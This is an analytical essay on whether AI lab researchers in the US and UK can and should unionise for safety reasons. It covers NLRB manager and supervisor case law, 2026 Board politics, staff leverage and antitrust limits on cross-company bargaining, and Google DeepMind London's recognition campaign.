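The National Labor Relations Act doesn't mention managers, but courts have read an exclusion into it. The National Labor Relations Board had been willing to let managers unionise unless this created a conflict of interest. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974), a case about a company's buyers, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress meant to exclude all managers. It defined them as people who "formulate and effectuate management policies". They need not have subordinates.

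*NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) applied that definition to professionals. The professors at Yeshiva, a private university in New York, had voted for a union, and the university refused to bargain. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the professors were managers because they decided which courses to offer, how to grade and whom to admit. One dean estimated that 98% of their hiring recommendations took effect, and the teachers at one school had blocked a move to Brooklyn. The Court said that, in industrial terms, the professors determined the product, the terms on which the university offered it and the customers it served.

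Two of the sample demands, the bans on unsafe releases and on military sales, concern the same matters. Asking for a say in these decisions does not make someone a manager, but AI researchers who already make them might be in the same position as the professors.

The NLRB's lawyers argued that the professors were exercising independent professional judgement, not carrying out management's wishes. The Court replied that the two were inseparable at such a university, because the professors and the administration both wanted academic excellence. It also worried that union membership would divide the professors' loyalty. The administration's right to overrule the professors made no difference to the Court, since it rarely did so. A lab that describes safety as its mission could likewise argue that its safety staff and management want the same thing, and that a union would divide the staff's loyalty.

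The majority did limit who counts as a manager. Professionals qualify only if they do more than similar professionals routinely do, so professors are not managers merely because they plan their own courses or supervise their own research.

Justice Brennan, in dissent, thought the administration took the professors' advice for their expertise, not because they represented management. He warned that an employer could deny its staff bargaining rights just by consulting them on lesser matters and accepting their advice.

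The Board later read the exclusion more narrowly. In *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014), a case about teachers with no route to tenure, it required proof that staff actually controlled policy, and a handbook giving them a role was not enough. Fisher Phillips' *Key NLRB Decision Opens a Wide Door for Faculty Organizing* predicted further litigation over the change.

### Aerospace engineers in San Diego

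Most AI companies have a clearer chain of command than Yeshiva did, so an older case about engineers may be a better guide. In the NLRB case *General Dynamics Corp* (1974), a union sought to represent staff at the company's Convair aerospace division. The two sides disagreed about more than 1,600 people, including over 1,000 senior engineers and scientists. The company argued that these senior staff made policy, because they took turns leading projects and their findings could change the direction of the business.

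The Board disagreed. The engineers' work ended in reports and recommendations, and executives then decided whether to act on them. The Board pointed out that a company may also change course on the advice of its lawyer or accountant, and that this doesn't make the adviser a manager. It added that if all the disputed staff were supervisors, Convair would have had about two supervisors for every worker.

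Some of the other jobs at Convair resemble work at an AI lab:

| Job | What the staff did | Counted as employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | Ran a project and sent the results to a superior for approval | Yes |
| Engineering drawings checker | Checked documents against company rules and released them for manufacture | Yes |
| Systems analyst | Prepared policy directives for a management manual | Yes |
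| Change analysis board member | Decided how to carry out design changes, apparently with the final say | No |
| Senior quality assurance specialist | Reviewed contracts for quality, and could order extra staff or training | No |
| Price estimator | Set cost estimates that in effect bound the company's negotiators | No |

The results for the checkers and the analysts are weak precedents, because both sides had agreed that these staff were not managers. The Board's reasoning about supervisors is also weaker now. It relied partly on the professional nature of the project leaders' instructions to colleagues, and the Supreme Court later rejected that kind of argument in *Kentucky River*. The Board's reasoning about managers is stronger, because the Court cited the decision with approval in *Yeshiva*.

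### Four jobs at an AI lab

A research engineer who designs experiments, trains models and reports the results to a director is almost certainly an employee, like the senior research engineers at Convair. That might change if the lab's researchers collectively chose its research programme and executives nearly always approved their choices.

A team lead is at greater risk of counting as a supervisor. Matching six colleagues to projects for the next quarter, based on their skills, looks very much like assigning under *Oakwood*. A lead who regularly spends an eighth of their time on this is probably a supervisor. One who only asks a colleague to rerun a test, or divides tasks evenly, probably isn't. Job titles don't settle the question, so a lab could not exclude engineers just by calling them leads.

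A safety researcher whose report can block a release resembles Convair's project leaders if executives weigh the report against other things and sometimes launch anyway. If the report stops the launch by itself, the closer comparison is with the change analysis board. The case is harder when the report is formally advice but executives always follow it. *Yeshiva* suggests that such a researcher may be a manager, because the Court looked at effective control rather than final authority.

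The kind of judgement a researcher exercises also matters. A researcher who runs fixed tests and reports whether the model reached a pass mark is applying somebody else's policy. Researchers have much more of a manager's discretion if they can decide that the pass mark is too low and hold back a model that met it.

The person who writes the company's safety policy has the weakest claim of the four to employee status. Someone who decides which dangers the lab will test for, and how much risk it will accept, is formulating policy in the ordinary sense of the words. Someone who turns executives' decisions into clear prose could cite Convair's systems analysts, though the agreement between the parties limits how much that comparison helps.

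### More power over releases, less claim to a union

Safety campaigners usually want safety staff to have more authority, such as a veto over launches or seats on an oversight body. That authority could weaken the staff's right to unionise. A lab could offer its testers a formal veto shortly before a union election, then argue that they were managers and so had no such right. The veto would be useful, but the lab could later withdraw it, and in the meantime the testers might have lost their legal protection against punishment for using it.

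A good reply to this argument is that a tester who finds a model dangerous is doing a tester's job, just as a structural engineer who refuses to certify a bridge is doing an engineer's. The finding may cost the company a great deal, but that doesn't make it a decision about business policy. The limits the Court set in *Yeshiva* support this reply, since they protect professionals who carry out routine duties on assigned projects. If safety testers across the industry could normally hold up a release, doing so would be one of their routine duties.

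The reply is more persuasive for a narrow power than for a broad one. A researcher who reports that a model failed a test is stating a professional finding. If the same researcher says the company should not sell the model until its competitors agree to the same limits, that is closer to business strategy.

Giving the power to the union rather than to a particular job may also help. Brennan noted that some industrial unions have the exclusive right to recommend workers for an employer to hire, without their members becoming managers. A clause that let union-appointed testers object to a launch might work similarly, although his remark was about hiring and came in a dissent.

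### Directing AI agents

Some engineers now direct teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. An engineer who splits a project among 50 agents, checks their work and answers for their mistakes does much of what a supervisor does, but the Act defines a supervisor as someone with authority over "other employees", and software is not an employee. Being accountable for one's own work also doesn't make someone a supervisor under *Oakwood*, and a company would probably treat an agent's output as the engineer's own.

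The exclusion of managers contains no such wording. The professors at Yeshiva supervised nobody but themselves, as Brennan complained. A lab could argue that someone who commands a whole department's output, and spends millions of dollars on computing to get it, is running part of the business. The Board has counted production schedulers, and buyers who made substantial purchases, as managers.

If that argument covered everyone who uses agents, a lab might have hardly any employees left. The Board found a similar result absurd at Convair. A better test would be whether the engineer chooses the goals and budget or works within limits someone else has set.

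AI agents could also make some team leads less like supervisors. If a program assigns tasks to colleagues and the lead merely passes the assignments on, the lead no longer exercises independent judgement over them.

### The Board in late 2026

All of these questions would go to a Board that went almost a year without a quorum of three members, the minimum it needs to decide cases (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Two new members restored the quorum on 7 January 2026, and James Macy's arrival in August gave Republicans a three-to-one majority.

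By custom, the Board overturns a precedent only if three members agree. The Republican members can now do that without the vote of the one Democrat, David Prouty, and they reversed their first precedent in September. No member's term ends before 16 December 2027 (Frantz Ward, *With Recent NLRB Confirmations, the Table Is Set for Reconsideration*, 2026).

In a memorandum of 26 August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), General Counsel Crystal Carey named the rulings she wants to change. Jackson Lewis (2026) counted seven that she had challenged and six more that she planned to challenge. One of these rulings limits what employers can put in severance agreements, which matters for gagging clauses. Another, *Cemex* (2023), lets the Board order an employer to bargain if it breaks the law during an election campaign.

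The list does not include the rulings on supervisors and managers, but Carey says it is incomplete. An employer can also raise the issue without her by contesting a union's petition for an election, as Stanford University did.

### The Stanford petition and a first petition at an AI lab

In May 2026 a union asked to represent Stanford's residential assistants, students who help to run university housing for about $12,400 a year. An NLRB regional director ruled on 11 September that all 436 were employees and ordered an election. The director relied on *Columbia University* (2016), which gave student workers at private universities the right to unionise. Stanford asked the Board to review the decision and challenged the *Columbia* precedent.

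The union withdrew its petition on 5 October, the day before the planned vote. According to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026), the union feared giving the Board a chance to overturn *Columbia*. Unions now represent more than 199,000 student workers nationwide, and many of them depend on that ruling. Student unions at Berea College and Clark University withdrew petitions for similar reasons in 2025.

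AI researchers would be taking a smaller risk in one respect. *Columbia* is a Board ruling that reversed one from 2004, so three votes could reverse it too, whereas the right of professionals to unionise is in the Act, and only Congress can remove it. The Board could still read *Yeshiva* broadly and hold, for instance, that people who decide how a model should behave are making company policy. Employers could then use that ruling against engineers at other companies.

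The safest first petition would probably come from research engineers and testers whose managers clearly make the final decisions. It would leave out team leads, people who write safety policy and anyone who can veto a launch. If only a few people's status were in doubt, the Board could let them vote under challenge and postpone the question, as it did for several Convair staff. The lab could still refuse to bargain and go to court, and it might release many models before the case ended. Yeshiva's professors filed their petition in October 1974 and lost in February 1980.

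A union could avoid the Board by persuading the lab to recognise it voluntarily or by organising as a minority union. Otherwise, it faces a difficult choice over whom to include. The company is most likely to succeed in arguing that the staff with the most influence over a release have no right to unionise, but leaving them out would deprive the union of some of the people best placed to know whether a model is safe.

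## OpenAI and Anthropic: no staff union, and the 2026 proposals to organise

No union represents the researchers or engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Meta's AI division in the United States, and there is no public sign that anyone has petitioned the NLRB for an election at any of them. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes the May 2026 vote to unionise by Google DeepMind's London staff as a first for a frontier AI company. Some of Meta's London staff have also begun signing up colleagues, with help from the union United Tech and Allied Workers. One organiser told Tech Policy Press that they needed only 500 people to win recognition and hoped eventually for thousands.

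xAI's staff may have an extra obstacle. The company is now part of SpaceX, which the NLRB stopped overseeing in February 2026, so they might have to organise under the separate law for railways and airlines.

Unions are rare in tech. About 10% of American employees belonged to one in 2025, and 14.7% of those in professional jobs, according to Damage Magazine (2026). Teachers and nurses raise the professional average, and the rate in computing jobs is only a few per cent. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour, but suggests that AI and the immigration agency ICE are giving them new reasons to join.

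### The guards at the door

Security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic do have a union, SEIU-United Service Workers West, which represents about 14,000 officers in California, including those at Google and Meta. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026).

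On 2 September 2026 about 80 guards and union representatives met in San Francisco to authorise a strike over low wages, poor training, understaffing and a lack of health cover for their families (Jones, *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*, 2026). They called it an unfair-labour-practice strike, a type that gives strikers a right to their jobs back. Two weeks later they gave 72 hours' notice that they would refuse shifts from early that Friday, with two days of talks remaining, according to 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头“看门人”要罢工，办公室可能被迫关闭* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Business Insider report.

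In late August, Anthropic had already told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after Allied Universal warned the company that guards might walk out. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the union said it knew nothing about a strike. The researchers presumably kept working during those two days.

A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether cleaners, office staff or workers in the chip supply chain could press AI companies over safety if engineers wouldn't. American law makes that difficult. If Allied Universal's guards went on strike to make Anthropic delay a model, they would be using one company to put pressure on another, much as the dockers did over Soviet timber.

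### Why the researchers have not organised

High pay is the usual explanation for the lack of a union, but it can't be the whole reason. Lovely writes that big technology companies have largely held off unions with generous pay and benefits, yet airline pilots and professional football players are also well paid and are heavily unionised. Nobody at OpenAI needs a union to get a raise, but that doesn't explain why an employee who fears for the public wouldn't want one.

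Unvested shares are a better explanation. Companies typically hand over share awards in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. A researcher waiting for $3 million in shares has a lot to lose from a dispute with management, even a lawful one, because American employers can hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Employees on work visas may also have to leave the country, because someone who loses an H-1B job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor.

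Companies have used shares before to settle arguments about control. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they were worried about what it would do with their inventions. Lovely recounts that Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and that they stayed.

A union could bargain over some of this, asking that share awards keep vesting during a strike, that the company give notice before ending a visa holder's job, and that nobody lose shares without just cause. Staff would still have to risk organising before they had any of these protections.

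Researchers who dislike their employer can also work for a competitor, which is quicker than spending a year on a union campaign. Having that option makes a threat to stop work more believable, but it also means that the unhappiest people leave, and they would be the most likely organisers. In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs altogether, while others think they do more good by staying.

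Loyalty to the mission and the founders has probably mattered too. Curi (2026) points out in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that many of these companies began as idealistic research labs. The best evidence of this loyalty is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and within days he did. Few unions have ever had that much support or won so quickly. But the staff were acting on behalf of their boss and against the board that was supposed to supervise him. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loyalty and money both gave them reason to want Altman back, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the revolt.

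The last explanation is that researchers think they can persuade their employers, and in 2026 they had some reason to. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Besides the Illinois bill, the company gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

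OpenAI's own account gives its staff less credit. A spokesperson said the company's policy depends on what it sees in its technology and how fast the capabilities are advancing. Curi's sources also said executives were adapting to a public backlash and safety incidents.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" its work requires. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) described them as safety experts and quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of dismissing the people hired to keep the public safe. The public can't easily tell which account is right. Under a typical union agreement, the company would have had to prove its accusation to an arbitrator. Without such an agreement, the remaining staff have to judge for themselves how freely they can argue.

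Shares and the belief in persuasion seem to be the main reasons that staff at the two companies have no union. They may also be the first to change, because staff can sell their shares once they vest, and more dismissals could make arguing look riskier than organising.

### Are researchers too scarce to replace?

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, whose readers include many people worried about AI risk, published an essay titled *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. *Unions for AI safety?* had already proposed a union that could slow AI development at several companies, whether or not their managers agreed. For such a plan to work, researchers must be hard to replace, companies must be willing to bargain over subjects the law doesn't require them to discuss, and staff must want more caution than management.

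The best researchers are scarce. Lovely calls a researcher at a leading company an irreplaceable part of "the most economically significant process in the world", meaning training increasingly capable models. Curi writes that a small group of researchers has become almost as influential in the AI safety debate as Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

This is a problem for a union, because Curi is describing a "small cadre", while an NLRB election needs a majority of everyone in the bargaining unit who votes. Most of those voters will be engineers who are valuable to the company but replaceable. Management already listens to the few researchers it can't replace, so they need a union least and would have to join mainly for other people's benefit. Stars and reserves in professional football belong to the same union, but unlike these researchers, the stars don't usually get to discuss strategy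 with the owner.

AI may reduce the scarcity. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) says that tech workers had enormous leverage only a few years ago and have since lost much of it, especially because of AI. At the frontier labs, AI already writes much of the code and does a growing share of the research. If most of the engineers walked out, managers could keep the AI agents running.

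Something similar happened at the American telephone company AT&T in August 1983. More than 600,000 employees struck for about three weeks, but automatic switching and managers kept most calls going. The strike disrupted installations and repairs more. An AI lab might likewise keep up routine coding and testing during a strike, but fall behind on deciding what to try next or working out why a training run had failed. Nobody outside the labs knows how long it would take for those delays to do serious harm, and the answer probably changes with every new model.

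Lovely expects staff to lose their leverage entirely if AI can do all of a lab's research, because the company could then buy computer chips instead of hiring people. In May he thought this would happen later than the end of the year, the date some people in the industry were predicting. The leverage would not necessarily pass to anyone else who might restrain the company. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026), a blog post about AI systems as workers, argues that even when AI systems matter as much to a company as its human staff, they will find it harder to gain leverage over it than those staff do.

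The usual reply is that staff should therefore organise quickly. A collective agreement signed while researchers are scarce would bind the company until it expired, even if they stopped being scarce halfway through. This is an advantage over a letter, but it lasts only a few years. After that, the union would be negotiating with a company that no longer needed its members, and it would lose the terms on products first.

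The strikers' demands also matter. If they want shorter shifts before a launch, the company can agree and have them back the next day. If they refuse to make models more capable until safety research catches up, the company has no quick way to end the strike, because making models more capable is most of the job. It would look for other people or machines to do the work. Lovely similarly thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their company signs a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to turn it away from its main goal of automating human work.

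### Would a company bargain without a legal duty?

Several of the sample demands, including the ban on releasing models that fail their tests, are probably permissive subjects, which a company can refuse to discuss. Supporters of a union hope the company would discuss them anyway, because losing its researchers would hurt it more than talking to them.

OpenAI's record is somewhat encouraging. It had no legal duty to publish its views on super PACs, support state bills or reinstate Altman, but it did all three after pressure from staff. SEIU's guards are perhaps a better precedent because they have a formal union. The NLRB cannot certify a union for guards if the union also admits other workers, as SEIU does, so these guards have depended on contractors recognising the union voluntarily, often after public campaigns.

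Google is the main counterexample. It has never bargained with the Alphabet Workers Union, and it went to court to avoid bargaining with the YouTube Music team. The difference may be that Google could do without that team, whereas OpenAI in 2023 faced losing nearly all its staff within days.

The comparison suggests that a union's leverage depends on how much refusing its demands would hurt the company, and how soon. A small union spread thinly over a workforce as large as Alphabet's can't do much harm. One that included most of the people working on the next model at a smaller lab probably could, at least for now. But a company that gives in to a sudden threat may not want a permanent organisation that can repeat it every few years, so staff who have won concessions informally might find management much less friendly once they asked for recognition.

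Labour law restricts even friendly employers. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that an employer breaks the law if it accepts a minority union as everyone's representative, even if it honestly believes the union has majority support. An employer also may not set up or fund its own union. An AI company that created a staff council on pay, workloads and safety to show good faith could therefore face a case before the NLRB. A council that discussed only the safety of models would probably be lawful, since a body that doesn't deal with working conditions doesn't count as a union.

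A looser alternative is a pledge in which employees would agree in advance to resign together if the company crossed a defined line. An outsider would hold the signatures and tell the company only how many there were. A pledge needs no election, majority or ruling on who counts as a manager. Its main weakness, as with any resignation, is that employees who have left can no longer press their demands by withholding work.

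The line would be hard to draw. Nobody would believe that hundreds of people would each give up millions of dollars over one odd test result. A more serious line, such as a model escaping its developers' control, would be believable but might be crossed only when it was too late for resignations to help. A company could also study the wording and stop just short of crossing the line. A union can at least respond to such evasion by raising the matter again, and it can make small demands as well as large ones.

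### Do staff want more caution than their managers?

If they don't, a union could make matters worse. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* called this the main crux, and supporters have found it the hardest objection to answer.

Many researchers join a lab because they want to build the most advanced models. Another commenter, who had talked to a couple of people at the labs about unions, thought staff might want to go as fast as their leaders or faster, and recalled reports that people had left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. Staff who own shares have another reason to oppose delays. If a six-month delay took 5% off a company's value, an engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 on paper, with no guarantee that the delay had prevented anything.

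Evidence of what staff want is mixed. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Both staff and managers signed the July letter on pacing AI development, so it can't show whether staff are more cautious than managers. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the senior signatories included several Anthropic co-founders, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

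Readers also can't infer much from the signatures about the majority, who didn't sign. They may have disagreed, not bothered, or worried about their careers. A secret ballot on a specific demand would be far more informative, but no lab is publicly known to have held one.

The post's author answered the objection by arguing that a company whose managers have to bargain with staff would probably be more cautious than one whose managers decide alone, even if the staff were no more worried than the managers. The argument has some merit, because negotiation takes time and forces managers to explain themselves to people who understand the product. A union can also protect the worried minority through just-cause rules and grievance procedures that the majority supports for its own reasons.

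But the argument assumes that a union would ask for caution or at least hinder the company. It might instead bargain for a bigger share of the profits and then want the profits to grow. The author knew of no union that had put acceleration first, but some unions have fought for projects their critics considered dangerous. The Laborers' International Union, which represents construction workers, campaigned for the Keystone XL oil pipeline because its members would have built it. A commenter on the same post observed that workers often take action over their own safety but much less often over pollution that affects other people.

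A stronger reply is that a company that launches first keeps most of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Apart from their salaries, staff without shares are in much the same position as the public, and they might lose their jobs if the next model can do their work. This suggests that a union of contract workers and raters would be more cautious than one of senior researchers, although raters have much less power over the launch.

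Hiring could also change the answer over time. If a company comes to believe that safety-minded people slow it down, it can stop recruiting them. Federal labour law forbids employers to reject applicants for supporting a union, but it lets them prefer people who are keen to build quickly. Dismissals and resignations would have the same effect, since each worried employee who leaves is one fewer vote for a testing clause.

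So far the screening is more a worry than an established practice. Three dismissals at OpenAI, over conduct that outsiders can't judge, are too few to show it. The companies also need people who can find a model's flaws, and those people tend to worry. The movement of researchers between companies may be a larger problem. When cautious researchers leave one lab for another with a better reputation, a union at the lab they left becomes less likely to press for safety, and that is where the pressure would be most useful.

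A sensible first step would be for organisers to poll colleagues anonymously on each of the six sample demands before seeking recognition. If most staff wanted a right of refusal but not a ban on releasing models that failed their tests, a union could honestly demand the right of refusal on their behalf and leave the ban to regulators.

### One union for several companies

Even cautious employees have a reason to oppose their lab slowing down alone. If Anthropic's staff win a three-month testing period and OpenAI's don't, Anthropic loses customers and perhaps influence, while OpenAI still releases its model on schedule. *Unions for AI safety?* proposed that one union organise staff at several labs and make the same demand of each. An employer would have less to fear from accepting the terms if it knew its competitors faced them too.

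American unions have done this in other industries for decades. In 2023 the United Auto Workers struck against General Motors, Ford and Stellantis at the same time and won broadly similar agreements from all three. At the AI labs, the union would have to win recognition at each company separately. It could then negotiate with one company at a time, or with a group of them only if every participating company consented.

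The plan also needs unions at nearly all the competing labs. A lab without a union could keep working at full speed and hire anyone who found the others too slow, and American labour law would not cover Chinese labs. *Unions for AI safety?* raised the international problem but did not solve it. A union that covered three American companies might still be worthwhile if the rest of the industry was several months behind, since the leaders could delay briefly for testing without losing their lead.

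Cross-company bargaining would also raise antitrust questions. If three AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell, and the Sherman Act (1890) forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. A safety motive may not be a defence. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineering society that banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition might benefit the public, because Congress had already decided that competition was good.

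### When antitrust law leaves unions alone

A union is a group of workers who agree not to undercut one another. Congress exempted ordinary union activity, such as organising and striking, from antitrust law in the Clayton Act (1914) and the Norris–LaGuardia Act (1932) to stop courts from treating unions as illegal cartels. That exemption covers only what a union does on its own, but the courts have read the labour statutes as implying a second one for agreements between unions and employers, since it would make no sense to require companies to bargain and then punish them for the result. Four Supreme Court cases show how far this second exemption reaches.

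*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) began as a claim against Phillips Brothers, a small coal company, for unpaid contributions to a miners' welfare fund. The company replied that the union had conspired with large coal producers to drive small mines out of business by forcing the same high wages on every mine. The Court held that a union may decide for itself to seek the same wages from every employer, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those wages on others.

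A union could therefore ask OpenAI for the same testing staff it had won at Anthropic, but it could not promise Anthropic, as part of the deal, that it would make OpenAI accept them. Anthropic would want that promise before it agreed to slow down. A clause that took effect only once the other labs had signed something similar might avoid this problem, but a court might treat it as the same promise.

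In a case decided the same day, *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Court was more lenient. Chicago butchers had an agreement that stopped grocers from selling fresh meat before nine in the morning or after six in the evening. This limited competition, but the Court upheld it because the hours of sale were so closely tied to the butchers' working hours. A minimum testing period looks a little like the butchers' clause, but only if it affects the testers' hours, for example because they would otherwise work nights to meet the deadline.

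In *Connell Construction v. Plumbers Local 100* (1975), a union picketed Connell, a building contractor in Dallas, until the company promised to give plumbing and similar work only to subcontractors that had agreements with the union. The union did not represent Connell's own employees and did not want to. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the antitrust exemption did not apply, because the promise shut other subcontractors out of the market and was not part of a collective agreement. An AI union would also risk losing the exemption if it pressed a cloud provider to supply computing power only to labs that had accepted the union's safety terms.

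In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the employers. National Football League clubs had bargained jointly with the players' union over pay for reserve players. When the talks reached deadlock, the clubs together imposed a flat $1,000 a week, and 235 players sued them under antitrust law. The Court thought joint bargaining would be unworkable if employers risked an antitrust suit whenever they acted together after talks broke down. It stressed that the clubs' action grew out of lawful bargaining, concerned a subject the parties were required to bargain over, and affected only those parties. It left courts free to intervene where an agreement among employers was far enough removed from the bargaining process.

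AI companies that bargained jointly over pay, workloads or a right of refusal could probably rely on *Brown*. Staff would face the same risk as the players, because the ruling would also let the companies jointly impose their last offer. *Brown* is a poor fit for a joint ban on releasing certain models, because the ban would be at most a permissive subject of bargaining and would affect customers who took no part in the negotiations.

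| Arrangement | Does the labour exemption probably apply? |
|---|---|
| The union independently asks each lab for the same limit on testers' workloads | Yes |
| The union promises one lab that it will impose the same terms on another | No, under *Pennington* |
| Several labs bargain jointly with the union over a right of refusal | Yes, under *Brown* |
| Several labs and the union agree to hold back models that fail their tests | Doubtful, because the limit is on the product |
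| A cloud provider, under union pressure, agrees to supply only labs that accept the union's terms | No, under *Connell* |

If an agreement lost the exemption, a competitor, a customer or the government would still have to prove that it restrained trade unreasonably, and a court might uphold a short delay for defined safety tests. But successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can claim three times their losses, so company lawyers would probably advise against making such an agreement.

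A second ruling in *Pennington* is much more helpful. The mine union and the large coal companies had lobbied the government for rules that would hurt smaller producers, and the Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not break antitrust law, even if their purpose is to reduce competition. AI companies and their staff can therefore campaign together for a law that delays every lab's releases until they pass the same tests. A union could contribute dues, organisers and technical witnesses, and the law would also bind companies with no union members.

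## The recognition campaign at Google DeepMind in London

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have come closer to formal bargaining than anyone else at a frontier lab, although Google still doesn't recognise a union there. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions. It refused, and in November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). Their demands are mostly about military use of Google's AI, and none of them would directly stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

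### A withdrawn pledge and a members' vote

Staff began organising in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. One employee told WIRED that when they joined, the company "really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines". Staff began to join United Tech and Allied Workers, the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU).

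Much of the early anger was about Israel's use of Google's technology in Gaza. One supporter told Steinhorn that they joined out of a broader concern that AI helps authoritarian governments, including the American government. The organisers partly modelled themselves on Serbia's student protest movement, which avoided having visible leaders, and most speak to reporters anonymously.

The CWU branch was also working with Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, to win union recognition for Google's staff across the country. That campaign grew out of more ordinary concerns. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures, but not military contracts. The two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) over Google UK, and the committee's *CAC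 Outcome* page for the case is dated 21 November 2025. The application evidently didn't succeed, because Google said the following May that it recognised no union at either Google UK or DeepMind.

CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, Computer Weekly reported. Gizmodo, citing the Guardian, dates the vote to April 2026, when Google was reportedly preparing to sign its Pentagon deal. The CWU did not publish the number of voters, so 98% could mean 49 people out of 50 or 490 out of 500.

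On 5 May the staff sent management a letter asking it to recognise the CWU and Unite as their joint representatives. The letter gave Google the usual 10 working days to reply (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A Google spokesperson replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". Only union members had voted, so Google's objection had some merit, and headlines that week saying DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise were premature.

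### Refusal, talks and an application

DeepMind's senior leaders answered on 19 May, the last of the 10 working days. They rejected voluntary recognition but offered to keep talking through the conciliation service Acas, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union welcomed the offer and expected a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months".

The offer also gave Google more time by delaying any attempt to compel recognition, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained. The 20 working days allowed for talks ended in mid-June, unless the two sides extended them. The unions didn't apply to the CAC until 12 November.

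The staff thought the meetings in between went badly. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had stayed away and sent people from human resources and labour relations, who treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

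These accounts can be reconciled. Companies normally send human resources staff to discuss recognition, and those staff may have attended every meeting and answered every question about procedure. But they would have had no authority to cancel a Pentagon contract, which is what the employees wanted to talk about.

Management's resistance has been fairly mild by the standards of Google's American disputes. Employees told Steinhorn that the company at first argued that unions were undemocratic, even though the workers are asking for a ballot. They said managers had since been "timid".

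On the day of the application, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff and urged them to take part in the ballot. They wrote that they wanted a union, collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They expected the vote within months, much as the CWU had expected in May.

### Who would vote

Nobody has ordered a ballot, though staff may be expecting one. The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether an application can proceed, and most do, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). The committee then asks the employer and the unions to agree on the bargaining unit, and decides for them if they can't. By early December there was no public sign that it had completed either stage for DeepMind.

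Reports differ on whom the unit would cover. Bot Mutiny describes it as roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, the CWU as more than 1,000 workers at the London offices, and Steinhorn as the whole office of 1,200. All three figures could be right if roughly 1,000 of the 1,200 workers are product staff.

The difference could matter a good deal for safety. A unit of product staff would presumably include the people who work on Gemini, whose absence would hurt Google soonest. But it might exclude some of the researchers who study how models go wrong, and they would then have no vote on the union and would not be covered by any agreement it reached.

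The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote and that most of those will vote yes, which would take at least 301 votes in favour. Nobody outside the campaign knows how close they are to that goal. Hewett's reference to employees who oppose a union suggests there are some, though Google has a strong incentive to mention them.

### Prospect gets through the door

A third union may soon be recruiting the same people. On 2 November 2026 Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other professionals, announced an agreement that lets it speak to Google's staff across Britain. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect can recruit at the company's offices, including King's Cross in London. The union will use the access to explain the benefits of membership, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest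 big tech win* (Kelly, 2026).

Google reached its deal with Prospect under new British rules that help unions get into workplaces, not out of any new sympathy for unions. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* points out that the rules had taken effect only days earlier. The company has moved much more slowly on recognition, where the unions still have to prove their support.

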